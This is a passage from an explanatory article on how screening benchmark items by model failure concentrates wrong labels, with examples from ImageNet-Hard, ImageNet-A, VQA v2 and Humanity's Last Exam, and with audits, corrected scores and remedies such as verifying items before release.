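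Guo also tried two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, as judges, and counted a label as wrong if both rejected it. Both models rejected 65% of the wrong labels that the volunteer had found in the second half of ImageNet-Hard, but only one of the 14 in ImageNet-A.

Volkov and colleagues estimated the minimum number of wrong labels in each of six test sets derived from ImageNet, some of which were not built from model failures. They considered only pictures for which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, two very different models, chose the same category. They used ImageNet's corrected labels to measure how often this shared answer is wrong. If it conflicts with a derived set's labels more often than that, the excess should be due to wrong labels.

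In ImageNet-A, the two models agreed on 3,541 pictures. Their answer differed from the label for 14.80% of these, compared with 2.57% for the same categories in ImageNet:

(0.1480 − 0.0257) × 3,541 = 433 wrong labels

| Test set | Pictures | Estimated minimum of wrong labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 433 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 2,861 | 5.6% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 436 | 4.4% |
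| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 436 | 2.3% |
| CounterAnimal | 13,334 | 293 | 2.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 456 | 1.5% |

The true numbers may be much higher. For ImageNet-V2, the share is 11.9% according to the human relabeling that Guo used. But the figures are minimums only if the two models make the same mistakes no more often on the new pictures than on ImageNet's. That is doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose makers chose its pictures because a model had failed on them.

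### What corrections do to the scores

Guo rescored all 103 classifiers on the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard in two ways. One of these, lenient scoring, accepts ReImageNet's categories as well as the original answers, and it raised the best classifier's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. About half of that classifier's original errors were on pictures with no correct answer to match.

Strict scoring accepts only the categories that ReImageNet's annotators found, and leaves out pictures that contain none. On the remaining 4,767 pictures, the same classifier's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Strict scoring accepted 26% of the answers previously marked wrong, but rejected 13% of those previously marked correct because they named things that were not in the picture. The classifier had trained with ImageNet's labels and had apparently learned some of their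 mistakes, as EVA-02 had.

The 8.0 points overstate how much the wrong labels lowered this classifier's score, because lenient scoring still counts the old mistakes as correct.

The ranking changed less than one might expect from the scores. Kendall's τ between the old and new rankings was 0.93 under strict scoring, and classifiers in the top ten moved by at most two places. Kendall's τ was 0.90 on a sample from the whole test set, with lenient scoring and corrections from the AI judges.

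Correcting the labels did change one conclusion about a family of models. Researchers use sets like ImageNet-Hard to test whether a model handles difficult pictures better than its ordinary ImageNet score predicts. The 22 models that match pictures to names did 3.7 points worse than predicted with the original labels and 2.1 points better with the corrected ones. But this reversal depends on the AI judges' corrections. On the ImageNet half, where people made the corrections, these models still did worse than predicted, by 8.4 points rather than the 12.5 found with the original labels.

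### From pictures to exam questions

The relation θ = πc/f applies to any test with an answer key. Guo tested it on VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures in which the official answer is the most common of ten people's answers. Fewer than half of the ten had given the official answer for 19% of all the questions, and for 66% of the questions that six models all failed. One of the failed questions was why an animal's stripe is the way it is, and only one of the ten people had given the official answer, "photoshop". Most of these answers are disputed rather than wrong, but selecting the questions that models fail collects both kinds.

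The best-known test of language models to use such a screen is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) states that each question has an unambiguous answer that is easy to verify. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, specialists competing for $500,000 in prizes submitted more than 70,000 questions. A question went on to human review only if several leading models failed it or, if it was multiple choice, did no better than chance. About 13,000 questions passed this screen, so f was about 0.19.

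For questions with open answers, c is probably close to 1. The models had not trained on the answer key, so they would match a wrong answer only by making the same mistake as the question's author. If 5% of the submitted answers were wrong, then just over a quarter of the questions that passed the screen (about 0.05 / 0.19) would have had wrong answers. The reviewers, who all had graduate degrees, then had to find these wrong answers. They scored each question against a rubric, which takes less work than solving it independently. The makers also paid members of the public to report errors and removed the errors they confirmed.

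Later audits still found many errors. In September 2025, Skarlinski, Laurent and colleagues at the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions had incorrect or physically impossible answers. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. The answer to one question on metal fatigue depends on the maximum number of load cycles. Engineers commonly use either one million or ten million, but the key accepts only the result for ten million.

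*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit. Outside experts judged every question, answer and written solution, several models tried each question eight times, and a second group of experts made the final decision. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not settle the other 689, many of them in engineering and the humanities. Some of the revised questions needed changes only to the written solution, which does not affect scores, so the share of wrong answers is lower than these numbers may suggest.

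One of the corrected questions is about speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question asks how often the second model accepts if both are the same model. In theory the rate is exactly 1, but the answer key gave "less than 1" because of small rounding differences between calculations on a graphics chip. A model that gave the theoretical answer would have been marked wrong, and the screen selected for questions that models got wrong.

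Zhai and colleagues compared models' scores before and after the revisions, using only the questions without pictures. The last two columns cover questions whose wording or answer had changed.

| Model | Whole test, original | Whole test, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
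| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

As with ImageNet-Hard, the models' scores changed much more than their ranking. The seven models whose scores the paper lists stayed in the same order, apart from a tie between two of them.

All seven also did better on the revised questions than on the whole revised test. We would expect this if many of those questions were never especially hard and had passed the screen because of a faulty answer. But the experts saw models' answers while checking and repairing the questions, which may have biased some revisions towards answers that models give. The unsettled questions probably also lower the score for the whole test.

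If 20% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer scores 80%. Scale Labs gives this "noise ceiling" as the reason for HLE-Rolling, a version of HLE that the Center for AI Safety has kept correcting with help from outside experts. Its makers have also replaced some easy questions with harder ones, which could put wrong answers back into the key unless they check the new questions more thoroughly than the old.

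Concern about the ceiling presumably also motivated HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, adopted it in October 2026 in place of the original exam. Half of the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* page. For a model that scores 60%, the smaller size increases the 95% margin of error from about 2 points with 2,500 questions to about 3 with 1,000. That loss of precision is worth accepting if the refinement removed errors that had been lowering models' scores by 8 points or more.

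### Checking the survivors before release

The remedy is to verify the labels of the pictures that models get wrong before calling those pictures hard. Guo tried this with the 5,735 ImageNet pictures that at least 50 of 66 classifiers got wrong. The verified set contains only the 444 pictures that, according to both relabelings, show their labelled category and no other. Guo then tested the 36 classifiers that had not been used to select the pictures.

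| Pictures | Number | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole validation set | 50,000 | 79% |
| After the screen | 5,735 | 22% |
| After verification | 444 | 44% |

The verified pictures are still hard, so failure screens do find the kind of pictures builders want. But a builder who wants thousands of them must start with a very large pool. The strictest screen, which kept only pictures that all 66 classifiers got wrong, left 41 verified pictures, too few to rank models reliably.

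Few pools have been relabelled twice. Guo suggests that builders first run their screen on ImageNet, where the wrong labels are known, and report how many of them it keeps. For other material, people have to check the examples the screen keeps. For AdVQA, a set of questions that fooled models, at least two further annotators judged whether each question was valid. Only 10.5% of its questions have a disputed answer, compared with 19.2% in VQA v2, which had no failure screen.

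For exam questions, the equivalent of a second relabeling is to have another specialist solve each surviving question without seeing the author's answer. Where their answers differ, the author and the specialist can work out whether the author made a mistake, the wording allows both answers, or the question is simply hard. Discarding every disputed question would be quicker but would also remove some of the hardest sound questions.
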